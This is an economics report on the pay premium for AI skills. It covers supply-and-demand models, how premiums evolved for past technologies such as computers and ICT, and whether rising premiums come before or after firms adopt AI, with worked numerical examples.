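The series from Castaneda and colleagues belongs in the first row. If the posting share rose from 1.25 to 3.5 percent, AI postings went from about 13 to 36 per thousand other postings, an increase of 1.05 in logs. The premium rose by about 0.08. With σ at 2, the implied rise in demand is 2 × 0.08 + 1.05 = 1.21, so demand more than tripled. Quantity accounts for 87 percent of that rise. The share would be 90 percent with σ at 1.41 and 77 percent with σ at 4.

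These numbers are rough, mainly because q in the model counts people in jobs, not postings. If employers had failed to fill any of the extra AI vacancies, q would not have changed and the implied rise in demand would be only 0.16. That is unlikely, but even if employers filled AI vacancies as easily as others, AI employment would rise more slowly than postings because most people stay in their jobs from one year to the next. For example, if 30 percent of jobs turned over each year and the AI share of hires climbed steadily from 1.25 to 3.5 percent over three years, the AI share of all jobs would reach only 2.1 percent. Demand would then have risen by about 0.69, which is a doubling, and quantity would still account for roughly three-quarters of the rise.

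The share of job postings that ask for AI skills can also rise without new demand. Koll and colleagues cite research showing that employers list more requirements when the labor market is slack, and may keep them as the market recovers. An employer who adds "ChatGPT" to an old job description increases the count of AI postings without creating a new kind of job. The rise in the premium may also be partly a composition effect, although quantity would then account for an even larger part of the total.

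A real shortage of AI skills can exist while the number of people who have them is growing very quickly. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026) reports that supply has not kept up with the surge in demand for AI skills, that training programs are struggling to keep pace and that firms find it increasingly difficult to recruit. A rising premium is consistent with that. But if σ is 2 and ε is 0.5, demand has to outgrow the supply shift by only 0.20 for the premium to rise by 0.08. In the turnover example, demand rose by 0.69 and supply by 0.49.

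### When workers cannot easily switch

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) attributes the large differences in supply elasticity between technologies to skill specificity, meaning how far the skills a new technology requires differ from those used in other work. If the difference is large, experienced workers can't easily move into the new jobs. Relative pay then rises more and employment less, and the transition takes longer because it depends on young people training for the work.

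One study of the United States compares the spread of electricity, assembly lines and other manufacturing innovations after 1900 with the spread of information and communications technologies (ICT) after 1980. For each period, it uses census data on men aged 16 to 64 to examine whether pay and employment grew faster in the occupations most exposed to the new technology.

In the ICT episode, the relative pay of exposed occupations rose quickly between 1980 and 1990, but their relative employment didn't grow until after 2000, by which time the pay advantage was shrinking. In the manufacturing episode, employment in exposed occupations rose quickly between 1900 and 1920, but manufacturing workers' relative pay changed little before 1930. Over 40 years, the shift in employment was about twice as large as in the ICT episode.

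Workers' ages explain much of the contrast. Men aged 30 and over moved into manufacturing occupations almost as readily as younger men, whose response was only 21 percent larger. After 1980, older men hardly moved into ICT-intensive occupations, and younger men's response was 124 percent larger. Employment in ICT-intensive occupations also grew more among younger workers in all 17 developed countries that Adão and colleagues examined.

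Skill specificity here means how far an occupation is from the rest of the economy, based on scores for how much manual, routine and cognitive work it involves. ICT-intensive occupations were much further from other work in 1980 than manufacturing occupations were in 1900. The pattern also appears within the ICT episode, where exposure to ICT raised pay more and employment hardly at all in occupations whose tasks were unusually different from those of other jobs.

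The theoretical model by Adão and colleagues adds generations to supply and demand. Existing workers can switch jobs but keep the skills they have, while new entrants choose their skills based on the pay they expect over their careers. In the notation used above, they set σ at 3 and the short-run ε at zero for ICT. A demand increase of 0.30 would then immediately raise the premium by 0.10 and leave quantity unchanged. As new workers replace retiring ones, quantity grows and the premium declines, which reproduces the sequence after 1980. Workers already employed when the technology arrived could expect to miss about half of the eventual shift in employment. When Adão and colleagues make ε extremely large but change nothing else, including the size of the innovation, the model reproduces the manufacturing episode, in which employment grew fast and pay changed little.

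A high premium can therefore accompany slow diffusion. A forecaster in 1990 who took the high pay in ICT-intensive occupations as a sign that employment there was about to surge would have been at least ten years early. Adão and colleagues point out that slow growth in demand does not explain the delay well, because pay would then have risen slowly too.

The comparison has some weak points. The census didn't ask about income before 1940, so the evidence on early manufacturing pay comes from broader wage statistics. The task scores for 1900 are based on what occupations involved decades later. Adão and colleagues can't completely rule out that moving between jobs of any kind was easier in the early 1900s, and they don't establish how much of the difference between the episodes comes from skill specificity.

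They leave open whether AI will resemble ICT or manufacturing, but their results suggest an early test. If older workers move into the new jobs more slowly than younger ones, skill specificity is probably high and the transition will be slow. For AI, specificity may depend on the type of skill. Training a neural network requires mathematics and programming that most workers don't have, whereas an accountant who uses a chatbot is still mostly doing accounting. Koll and colleagues interpret the larger premium for AI-builder skills as a sign that expertise in producing AI is scarce. If AI-user skills are easy to learn, their premium would stay small even during rapid diffusion, and a forecaster should look for it in the number of jobs instead.

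Workers' ability to move between occupations is also central to recent models designed with AI in mind. *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) treats it as one of three forces that determine how a new technology affects pay across occupations. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) adds that AI tends to affect groups of occupations with similar skills. A worker whose job loses value is then likely to find that the easiest jobs to switch to have lost value too, so AI produces large differences in pay but only small shifts in employment.

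### Expected demand and delayed supply

The simple model assumes that workers respond to today's premium, but people choosing a career care about future pay. Training also takes time. Kuehn and Salzman describe how the supply of engineers lags behind demand because the education is long and rigid, so pay can rise sharply in the short run and then go through cycles. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* examines petroleum engineers, whose starting salaries rose in the early 2000s because of an oil boom and a wave of retirements. Universities responded by producing four times as many graduates in 2013 as in 2003.

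Such delays can make the premium fluctuate while demand is constant. Suppose σ is 2, ε is 1 and demand rises once by 0.30, but workers respond to the previous year's premium. In the first year nobody has trained yet, so the premium rises by 0.15. That attracts enough people to cut the increase to 0.075 in the second year. The lower premium then drives some of them away, so the increase rises to about 0.11 in the third year. It eventually settles at 0.10. A forecaster might mistake these swings for a collapse and recovery in demand, when demand hasn't changed since the first year.

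Students' foresight reduces these swings. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that enrollment in American engineering programs was highly sensitive to career prospects, and that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fits the data reasonably well. In that model, the National Academies explain, students are less likely to enter engineering if many others are already enrolled, because they expect to graduate into a crowded market. Recruiting abroad also makes the cycles faster and the changes in pay smaller, because employers may wait only about a year for new engineers, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018).

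Expectations can even keep a premium steady while demand collapses. Horton and Tambe (2025), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, studied an online labor market after Steve Jobs announced that Apple would no longer support Adobe Flash, a popular toolset for building internet applications. Demand for Flash developers plunged, but the study found no evidence that their wages fell. Part of the reward for Flash work had been experience that would be valuable later. Once that prospect disappeared, many developers, especially younger ones with other skills, quickly left for other work. In the model, this corresponds to D and s falling together. If each falls by 0.30, the premium doesn't change and quantity falls by 0.30.

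The same mechanism could hold down the premium for AI skills during a boom. An engineer who expects experience with AI to raise her earnings for decades may accept a lower salary now to get it. If she came to believe that AI would soon do the work itself, she would want a higher salary now. Horton and Tambe found that workers avoided projects that used declining skills unless employers paid them substantially more. So when employers and workers both become more optimistic about AI, the demand for AI skills and the supply of them rise together, and the premium could rise or fall. This weakens the capability hypothesis, which depends on optimism inside AI laboratories raising the pay they offer.

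### Bargaining and the wider technology job market

In practice, pay for a skill depends partly on what each worker could earn elsewhere, which the simple model leaves out by assuming a single market price for each skill. Suppose an engineer is worth $200,000 a year to her company, her best outside offer is $150,000, and her pay is set halfway between the two, at $175,000. If a rival then offers her $180,000, her pay rises to $190,000, an increase of almost 9 percent, even though her company's use of AI has not changed.

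Job offers from other employers may be getting scarcer in occupations where AI can do much of the work. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares American occupations by how exposed they are to the technology. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with a wage decline of 4.9 percent in official data and 8.7 percent in posted pay, with no detectable change in employment. Workers in more exposed jobs also moved between employers less often. A fall in demand could produce this pattern if the workers had nowhere else to go, but fewer moves also suggest that they had fewer offers to bargain with. If workers with AI skills keep getting outside offers while their colleagues stop getting them, the premium will rise because their colleagues' pay has weakened.

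Employers can also respond to outside offers with stock options instead of higher salaries. Campbell found that 40 percent of the IT workers in his sample received them. Options suit companies in volatile industries where replacing staff is expensive, because they gain value when the company's share price rises, which is often when rivals' offers improve too. A technology boom can therefore raise AI specialists' total pay much more than it raises their advertised salaries.

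Benefits have a similar effect. Castaneda and colleagues found that AI postings are more likely than comparable ones to offer remote work and parental leave. They also cite research in which American technology workers would accept 25 percent less pay, on average, for a remote or hybrid job. If employers ordered AI staff back to the office and raised salaries to compensate, the measured premium would rise even if demand for AI skills stayed the same.

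A general shortage of technology workers can also raise the premium. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Slow Adjustment in Tech Labor* describes companies and policymakers complaining of a persistent lack of Americans to fill computer jobs. Horton and Tambe found that employers couldn't avoid such shortages by using older technologies, because workers with those skills were scarce too. Log premiums add, so this effect is easy to separate in principle. If AI engineers earn 10 log points more than other programmers, who earn 20 more than everyone else, AI engineers have a premium of 30 over the rest of the economy. If a hiring boom then raises all programmers' pay by 5 log points, that premium rises to 35, but the gap between AI engineers and other programmers stays at 10. Comparing postings within the same occupation and year, as Koll and colleagues do, removes the extra 5.

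## What happened to pay premiums as earlier technologies spread?

If people keep learning a new skill, its pay premium should eventually shrink, even while demand is still growing. Earlier technologies give some idea of how long that takes, but most of the evidence is indirect because it concerns which jobs mention a technology, not what employers pay for a given job.

### Computers and pencils

Economists had a similar debate about computers in the 1990s. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1993) found that Americans who used a computer at work earned roughly 10 to 15 percent more than similar workers who didn't. *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) used German surveys that also covered other tools, and found a similar premium for workers who used computers and for those who used pencils. This suggested that employers may not have been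 paying for computer skills.

Pencil skills aren't scarce, so the pencil premium must come from something else. People who write at work tend to have better-paid jobs, and may have abilities that employers value but surveys don't record. Computer users could have earned more for the same reasons. The German results show that this kind of comparison can produce a sizable premium for a skill that almost everyone has, though they don't prove that computer skills were worthless.

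The same test would work for AI. A researcher could rerun the regression that yields an AI premium of 25 or 30 percent, replacing the AI skills with an ordinary office skill, such as making presentations. If that skill also seemed to pay 20 percent extra, most of the AI premium would probably reflect the jobs that use AI skills rather than the skills themselves.

Koll and colleagues report that postings with a newly coined job title but no new skills pay about 0.3 percent less than comparable postings, which is effectively no difference. Postings with new skills but no new title pay 2.2 percent more, and those with both pay 3.6 percent more. Because a new title alone earns no premium, the premium for new skills is less likely to be merely a marker of fashionable employers. The premium for AI-user skills is still open to the pencil objection, because using a chatbot in 2026 is much like using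 a desktop computer in 1989, and most of that premium disappeared in the strictest comparison.

### Which jobs mention a technology

In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues follow 1,286 technologies from invention into ordinary jobs. They started with about three million American patents and picked out two-word phrases that appeared in heavily cited ones but not in a large sample of English from before 1970. They then used Wikipedia entries to separate the technologies from phrases for new problems and management jargon. A technology "emerges" in the first year when it has a substantial number of patents and is about to begin five years of rapid growth. By this definition, smartphones emerged in 2001.

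The researchers also searched 321,373 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors, to see which technologies mattered most to business. Finally, they searched roughly 200 million job postings, mostly from 2010 to 2019, and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of the technologies. In a random sample that they read, 91 percent of the mentions described something the worker would do, such as entering data on a touch screen.

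By the paper's measure, 57.1 percent of the jobs that mention a technology in the year it emerges require a college degree. For comparison, about 30 percent of American workers had one in 2015. The share of these jobs requiring a degree falls by 0.23 percentage points a year and is still about 50 percent after three decades.

Kalyani and colleagues assign each posting the share of graduates in its occupation, taken from a 2015 census survey, rather than using the degree requirements in the advertisement. A posting for a software developer therefore gets the same value in 2010 as in 2019, and the average can fall only if the technology spreads to occupations with fewer graduates.

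An earlier version of the paper, *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), studied 29 technologies and reported that average earnings in the related jobs fell from $70,468 to $60,608 within a decade of a technology's emergence, a drop of 14 percent that the paper rounds to 15. It assigned each job posting its occupation's average wage in 2015 instead of using the advertised salary, so the drop reflects a shift in postings toward lower-paid occupations rather than a fall in advertised pay.

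The 14 percent therefore comes entirely from a change in the mix of jobs, like the fall in the raw premium when software jobs become a smaller share of AI advertisements. Smartphone jobs, for example, came to include sales and repair work as well as engineering.

The later paper keeps this pay measure as a secondary result. Average pay starts at $71,521 in the year a technology emerges and declines so slowly that it would take about 70 years to reach the national average. The 29 technologies in the earlier version also seem to have spread unusually quickly to less educated workers. Their graduate share fell by 0.96 percentage points a year, compared with 0.49 in the most similar calculation for the larger set. Even in the 2021 version, the decline was only a third as fast when Bloom and colleagues used all 305 phrases their software had found instead of a list they had edited by hand.

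AI was one of the 29 technologies. Its graduate share was already falling in data that ended in 2020, although demand for AI workers was growing rapidly.

Kalyani and colleagues found that about 22 percent of the general decline in the graduate share occurs because work shifts from developing a technology to using it. Requirements for training or experience with the technology explain none of the decline. They tentatively conclude that technologies become more standardized, so people with less education can use them.

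The shift from development to use also affects where the jobs are. Geographic concentration falls by 18.5 percent in a technology's first decade, and at that rate jobs would take more than 50 years to spread evenly across the United States. For jobs using a technology, concentration falls by about 3.6 percent a year, compared with 1.4 percent for jobs in research, development and production. The true difference is probably larger, because the software that sorted the postings put about a third of them in the wrong group. If AI follows this pattern, AI-builder jobs will stay concentrated in a few expensive cities long after AI-user jobs have spread, and a premium estimated without controlling for location will partly reflect the cost of living in those cities.

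None of these figures cover the last stage of diffusion. Employers stop mentioning a technology once they can take it for granted, as they did with electricity. The most ordinary jobs then drop out of the count, leaving the more specialized ones. Skill levels could therefore decline faster than the figures show.

### Pay for new kinds of work

*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to measuring a change in the price of the same work. The researchers use workers' actual earnings and identify new kinds of work from an index of job titles. The US Census Bureau adds a title to the index when enough people report it. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was added in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. The researchers matched the index to workers' own descriptions of their jobs in a census survey from 2011 to 2023. About 18 percent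 of workers had a kind of job added to the index since 1970.

These workers earned 15.6 log points more than everyone else. Most of that gap disappears when the comparison is within detailed occupations, which leaves 2.7 log points. Controls for education, age and other personal characteristics, and for industry and county, reduce it to 1.8. The premium depends heavily on when the title entered the index:

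| Title introduced | All new work | Linked to technology | Other new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | About 0 | −1.3 |

The figures are in log points and compare workers' earnings with those of similar workers in kinds of jobs that already existed in 1970. A language model classified job titles as linked to technology (such as "wind turbine erector") or not (such as "drama therapist"), and human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of a sample of its classifications. Koll and colleagues found a similar pattern in advertised pay, where new skills connected to breakthrough patents earned a markedly larger premium than other new skills.

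If the older titles once paid as well as the newest ones do now, the table implies that the technology premium declines slowly, by roughly a quarter of a log point a year. The midpoints of the first two periods are 19 years apart, and the premium is 5.2 log points lower for the older titles. The midpoint of the third period is another 15 years earlier, and the premium is lower by about a further 3.9 log points. At that rate, the premium would take more than seven years to fall by 2 log points, which was the uncertainty in a single quarterly estimate of the American AI premium before 2023.

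But the older titles may never have paid that well. All the earnings are from 2011 to 2023, so the table compares different jobs at the same time and doesn't follow any job as it ages. Autor and colleagues respond that the premium is lower for older titles both with and without a link to technology, and that it's hard to see why the newest titles in both groups would be intrinsically better paid. That makes it more likely that premiums fade as titles age, but a broader change in which jobs get new names could have affected both groups.

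The mix of workers in a job may also change. Autor and colleagues linked individuals' records from the 1940 and 1950 censuses and found that 19 percent of people doing new work in 1940 were doing new work again in 1950, compared with 7 percent of other workers. Many had moved to an even newer kind of job. If the most able workers leave first, average pay in their old job will fall even if employers would still pay any given worker the same. Those who had done new work in 1940 also earned about 1 log point more in 1950 than similar workers, on top of any premium for their current job. Workers may therefore keep some of the premium after the job that earned it is no longer new.

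A forecaster's most important uncertainty is why the premium fades. Autor and colleagues can't tell whether it faded because more people learned the work or because employers wanted less of it. For AI, a forecaster would need employment figures to tell which.

### The pace of new technologies

An average premium covers technologies of many ages. In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) study how the average changes when new technologies start arriving faster. Their premium is the extra pay college graduates earn. They assume graduates learn new technologies faster than other workers. That advantage fades as each technology becomes standardized.

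An earlier draft, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025), in *New Technologies and the College Premium*, sets out the equations. In the simplest case, the log premium is:

p = [ln(A / B) − ln(h / ℓ)] / σ

- A is the total weight of graduates in production. It adds up, over all the technologies in use, each technology's importance in the economy multiplied by its reliance on graduates.
- B is the same total for workers without degrees.
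- h and ℓ are the numbers of graduates and other workers.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between them.

This is the supply and demand equation p = (D − q) / σ, where demand, D, is ln(A / B). Katz and Murphy had to infer demand from wages and employment. Here, demand comes from the ages of the technologies in use.

As a simplified example, suppose every technology lasts for two 40-year periods. Graduates have a weight of 0.57 in young technologies and 0.34 in old ones. All technologies are equally important, σ is 2 and the supply of graduates is fixed.

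- If 10 technologies arrive in every period, there are always 10 young ones and 10 old ones. A is 5.7 + 3.4 = 9.1, B is 4.3 + 6.6 = 10.9, and A / B is 0.83.
- If 20 arrive in every period, A and B both double. The ratio is still 0.83, so the premium is the same.
- If the pace jumps from 10 to 20, there are temporarily 20 young technologies and only 10 old ones. A / B rises to 14.8 / 15.2 = 0.97, which raises the premium by about 8 log points.
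- If the pace then stays at 20, the next period has 20 of each, and the premium returns to its original level.
- If the pace instead drops back to 10, there are 10 young technologies and 20 old ones, and the premium falls to about 8 log points below its original level.

The premium therefore rises when invention speeds up, but a permanently faster pace doesn't keep it high. A forecaster who saw the premium return to normal might wrongly conclude that a technological boom had ended, even though new technologies were still arriving twice as fast as before.

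Hassan and colleagues fit the full model to data on 6,259 technologies, which they traced through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job postings. According to NBER, the share of a new technology's jobs that require a degree falls from 57 percent at first to 34 percent 80 years later. The technology's presence in the job market peaks after 35 years. The number of new technologies appearing each year was 25 to 30 before 1970, rose to nearly 250 in the late 1980s and fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s.

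With that history, the model produces a college premium that rises 32 percent between 1980 and 2010 and then flattens. The actual premium followed a similar path, but in the 2025 draft the pace of invention explains only about a quarter of the growth in demand for graduates since 1980. The rest comes from changes in production that the model doesn't explain.

In their model, Hassan and colleagues also assume that every generation of technology is equally hard to learn. They contrast this with Caselli (1999), in which a technology that is easy to learn reduces wage inequality. A surge of easy-to-learn AI tools might therefore barely raise the premium, or even reduce it.

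### Legacy systems

A skill can also become scarce again late in a technology's life. In *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, Agrawal, Kim and Tambe (2026) matched job postings with workers' résumés to measure skill gaps, the differences between the skills firms require and those workers have. The gaps were large when firms first adopted a technology, shrank as firms and workers adjusted, and grew again once the technology became a legacy system, an old one that a firm still uses. Shortages of managerial and coordination skills also slowed the spread of new technologies, so a firm could have enough engineers and still struggle to use one.

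Agrawal and colleagues measured skills, not pay, but a growing gap could easily raise pay. Suppose a bank still runs its accounts on a 40-year-old mainframe. Young programmers have no reason to learn the system, and the people who know it are retiring. If the supply of experts shrinks faster than demand, the bank has to pay more for each one who remains, even though no other company would install such a system today. Pay doesn't always rise as a technology declines, though: Adobe Flash developers left at about the rate that demand for them fell, and their pay hardly changed.

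Workers who know older AI software could become scarce sooner than the mainframe example suggests, because companies replace AI software so quickly. For example, a hospital might depend on a diagnostic model built with a software library that most engineers no longer use. A rising premium for skill with that library would reflect the library's age, but it would look like new demand in an average over all AI skills.

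### What carries over to AI

The history gives forecasters better grounds for expecting individual AI skills to lose their premiums than for predicting when. Most of the measured changes took decades, and it isn't clear when to start counting for AI. Kalyani and colleagues date the emergence of machine learning to the early 1990s. If its presence in the job market peaked 35 years later, the peak would come in the late 2020s. Counting 35 years from the release of ChatGPT would put it in the late 2050s. AI tools could also become easy to use much faster than earlier technologies did, and averages over past technologies can't rule that out.

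The effect of new skills on the average probably matters more for a forecast. Suppose AI skills follow roughly the same path as technology-linked job titles, with a premium of 9 log points when new, 4 in middle age and 0 when old. If AI postings are divided equally among the three ages, the average premium is 4.3 log points. If a burst of new tools raises the share of postings that ask for new skills to 60 percent, leaving 20 percent in each of the other groups, the average rises to 6.2, even though each skill still loses value as it ages.

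Koll and colleagues found that the share of American job postings that listed at least one new skill, whether or not it involved AI, rose from almost nothing in 2010 to more than 10 percent in 2024. Some growth was inevitable, because a skill that first appeared in 2012 still counts as new in 2024. But Lightcast's list of AI skills has also grown, so some of the increase in the American AI premium since 2022 could reflect newer skills rather than higher pay for existing ones.

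A forecaster could check this by grouping AI skills by the year employers first asked for them and tracking each group's premium separately. For example, one group could contain skills that were already common in 2018, and another skills that appeared after ChatGPT. If the older group's premium fell while the overall average held steady, individual skills would be losing their premiums as new ones replaced them. If both groups' premiums rose, demand for AI workers would probably be outgrowing supply more generally. The forecaster would have to compare premiums within the same occupations, so that changes in the mix of jobs didn't distort the results.

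## Does the premium rise before firms adopt AI, or after?

If employers offer higher pay for AI skills before they start using AI, adoption should rise some months after the premium does. Checking this requires a good measure of adoption, but current measures of the share of American businesses using AI range from a quarter to more than half.

### Counting the firms that use AI

The main official source for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the Bureau sends the survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and that each business answers only once every twelve weeks.

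Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services." Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent by late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18 percent because the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions." Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company may not think of itself as producing goods, and that the old question missed firms that used AI only in departments such as finance or customer service. Under the new wording, adoption rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The series may break again because, since October 19,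 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, though it reminds businesses of the old name.

Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, measures AI adoption from payments rather than survey answers. It counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays for an AI product. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts the share of adopters at 56.8 percent in October 2026. For March, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compares Ramp's figure of 50.4 percent with a government figure of 18.9 percent. Part of the gap probably comes from the sample, since Ramp has data only on its own customers. The method can undercount adoption because it misses free tools and AI features inside other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). It can also overcount, since a company may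 pay for subscriptions its staff rarely use (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

Most researchers rely on the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, for international comparisons. It estimates that the share of firms using AI rose from around 7 percent in 2021 (cited by Castaneda and colleagues) to 20.2 percent in 2025 (OECD 2026). Adoption was 52 percent among large firms and 17.4 percent among small ones, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a European Union website. The British government's figure rose from 16 to 32 percent in a year (Ingham 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*).

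Surveys with looser definitions find much higher adoption rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI. The executives who used it themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week. A European Central Bank study found that around 70 percent of euro area firms used AI to some degree in 2025, but only 7 percent described their use as significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026).

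It also matters whether a measure of adoption counts firms or workers. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. The second figure is arguably the better one to compare with the wage premium, because wages are paid to workers.

### Why hiring might come first

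Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, treat the hiring of AI specialists as evidence of adoption. They had no good survey of which businesses used AI between 2010 and 2018, so they looked for the "footprints" that adoption leaves in job advertisements. An establishment that starts advertising for people who know machine learning or image recognition is presumably about to use those technologies.

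Their theoretical model makes the connection exact. To apply AI to a task, an establishment needs both AI capital, such as software, and its own AI workers:

a = min(k, ℓ)

- a is the amount of AI services the establishment gets.
- k is the AI capital it buys.
- ℓ is the labor of its own AI workers.

A firm's supply of AI services is limited by its software or its AI labor, whichever is smaller. An insurer with ten units of software and four units of AI labor gets only four units of AI services, so buying more software adds none until it hires more AI workers.

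Acemoglu and colleagues left out the information and professional services sectors because many firms there sell AI to others. In the remaining sectors, AI vacancies began rising rapidly after 2010 and accelerated around 2015. Establishments that were more exposed to AI in 2010–12, meaning their work involved more tasks that AI could do, later posted more of these vacancies. A difference in exposure about as large as the one between finance and mining was associated with about 15 percent more AI vacancies.

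These results support a link between AI hiring and work suited to AI. They can't show that hiring comes before adoption, because the paper uses AI vacancies to measure adoption. They also don't cover pay. In the model, every establishment hires AI workers at the going wage, so the wage rises only if many establishments try to hire at once and too few workers are available.

Still, the premium could rise before adoption at firms that build their own systems. Suppose a hospital group approves a project to predict missed appointments in January, advertises for a machine learning engineer in February, fills the job in June and starts using the system in November. If the group had to offer extra pay to attract the engineer, the premium would reflect the project nine months before the Census Bureau could record it. The posting share would also reflect it in February, even if the group offered no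 extra pay.

### Adopting AI without hiring anyone

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that counting vacancies may understate adoption if establishments can use outside AI workers in place of their own. Measuring adoption by vacancies was a reasonable simplification in 2018, but it is much less reasonable now that a firm can subscribe to a finished chatbot in minutes.

OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 small and medium-sized businesses and found that most use off-the-shelf products. The sample wasn't representative, but payment records suggest something similar. Kharazian reports that the median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, which is hardly enough for much custom engineering. The top 1 percent of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month. They are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical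 services, and they account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses in Ramp's data. A premium for AI builders might anticipate spending by these top firms, but it has little to do with whether the median firm subscribes.

Firms can also train their existing staff. Separate OECD research found that many firms are investing in retraining, and that fewer than 1 percent of workers need advanced AI skills. According to Tabarrok, 95.7 percent of businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment. Few were adding staff because of AI, though a business could have replaced an ordinary analyst with one who had AI skills without changing its total employment.

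Firms can adopt AI without hiring for AI skills, as health care shows. In the fall of 2026, 27.6 percent of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, more than the national average. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), the source of the 62 percent headline premium, found that only 0.9 percent of health postings worldwide asked for an AI skill in 2025. A clinic that buys AI software to write up doctors' notes counts as an adopter even if it never advertises for AI skills.

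The timing of growth in the posting share also suggests that much adoption came before hiring. Lightcast reports that the American share in 2025 was 55 percent higher than in 2024 and 72 percent higher than in 2022. This implies that the share grew by only about 11 percent in the first two years, from about 1.45 percent in 2022 to 1.6 percent in 2024, before reaching 2.5 percent in 2025. Adoption among Ramp's customers jumped earlier, in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Their adoption rate of 50.4 percent in March 2026 was a little less than double the rate at the start of 2025, which must therefore have been above 25 percent.

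This comparison is flawed because Ramp's customers probably adopt new software early, and the 2022 posting share may still have reflected the technology hiring boom. But the US supplement to PwC's 2026 study also found that postings for AI-user jobs dipped in 2023, just as businesses began to pay for chatbots.

In *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, Kharazian (2026) linked Ramp's payment records to workforce data for more than 21,000 American firms. Firms that adopted AI later increased employment by 10 percent, and the growth included entry-level jobs. This is consistent with firms buying AI first and hiring later, but the figure covers all jobs, not just those that require AI skills, and firms that expect to grow may be more willing to try AI.

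### A test of which comes first

A lead-lag test asks whether last year's premium improves a forecast of this year's adoption once the forecaster already knows past adoption and the posting share. Economists call this a Granger test, after the economist Clive Granger. The forecasting equation is:

A(t) = a + b·A(t−1) + c·S(t−1) + d·P(t−1) + error

- A(t) is adoption this year, and A(t−1) is adoption last year.
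- S(t−1) is last year's posting share.
- P(t−1) is last year's premium.
- a, b, c and d are coefficients that the forecaster estimates from past data.

If d is zero, the premium adds nothing to the forecast. Suppose a forecaster uses past adoption and the posting share to predict that 24 percent of firms will use AI next year. Adding the premium raises the prediction to 26 percent, and the true figure turns out to be 27, so the premium has cut the error from 3 percentage points to 1. To count as a leading indicator, the premium would have to reduce the error repeatedly, in years that the forecaster didn't use to estimate the coefficients.

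The equation should include past adoption because adoption has been rising steadily, and almost any other rising series would otherwise seem to predict it. It should also include the posting share because growing demand for AI workers tends to raise both pay and hiring. The forecaster should then run the test in reverse to see whether past adoption predicts the premium.

A demanding version would add firms' own plans as a fourth predictor. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent said they did, and adoption had met that expectation by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Around the end of 2025, firms' answers implied adoption of 22 percent within six months. Linear interpolation between the readings for early May (19.8 percent) and early October (24.6 percent) gives about 21 percent for mid-June.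 Two close forecasts don't establish a good record, but the survey data are free and directly measure firms' expectations about adoption, which is what is being forecast.

### Too few years to run it

The best estimates of the premium don't show whether it rises before or after firms adopt AI. Koll and colleagues pool five years into one estimate. Castaneda and colleagues track the premium over time, but alongside the posting share rather than adoption, and they find that both began rising in late 2022. Combining their series with the Census Bureau's adoption series would still leave very little data for determining the order.

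The Bureau first asked about AI in September 2023 and changed the question in November 2025. The premium series ends in December 2025. The two series therefore overlap on a consistent basis for about nine quarters, or eight after pairing each quarter with the one before. The equation has four coefficients, so only four observations would be left to test it. The OECD series would be worse because its yearly figures from 2021 to 2025 give only four pairs for four coefficients, so the equation would fit the past perfectly whether or not the premium had any predictive value.

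The quarters aren't independent either. Suppose that 80 percent of any deviation from each series' average persists into the next quarter (an assumed figure). By a standard approximation, the nine quarters would then provide as much information about the correlation between the two series as 9 × (1 − 0.8²) / (1 + 0.8²), or about two, independent observations. The Bureau's fortnightly figures would provide more readings but little more information, because adoption hardly changes in two weeks.

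The period also contains only one major turning point, the release of ChatGPT. Pay, hiring and adoption all responded to it, so whichever one has data that registers changes fastest could appear to lead the others.

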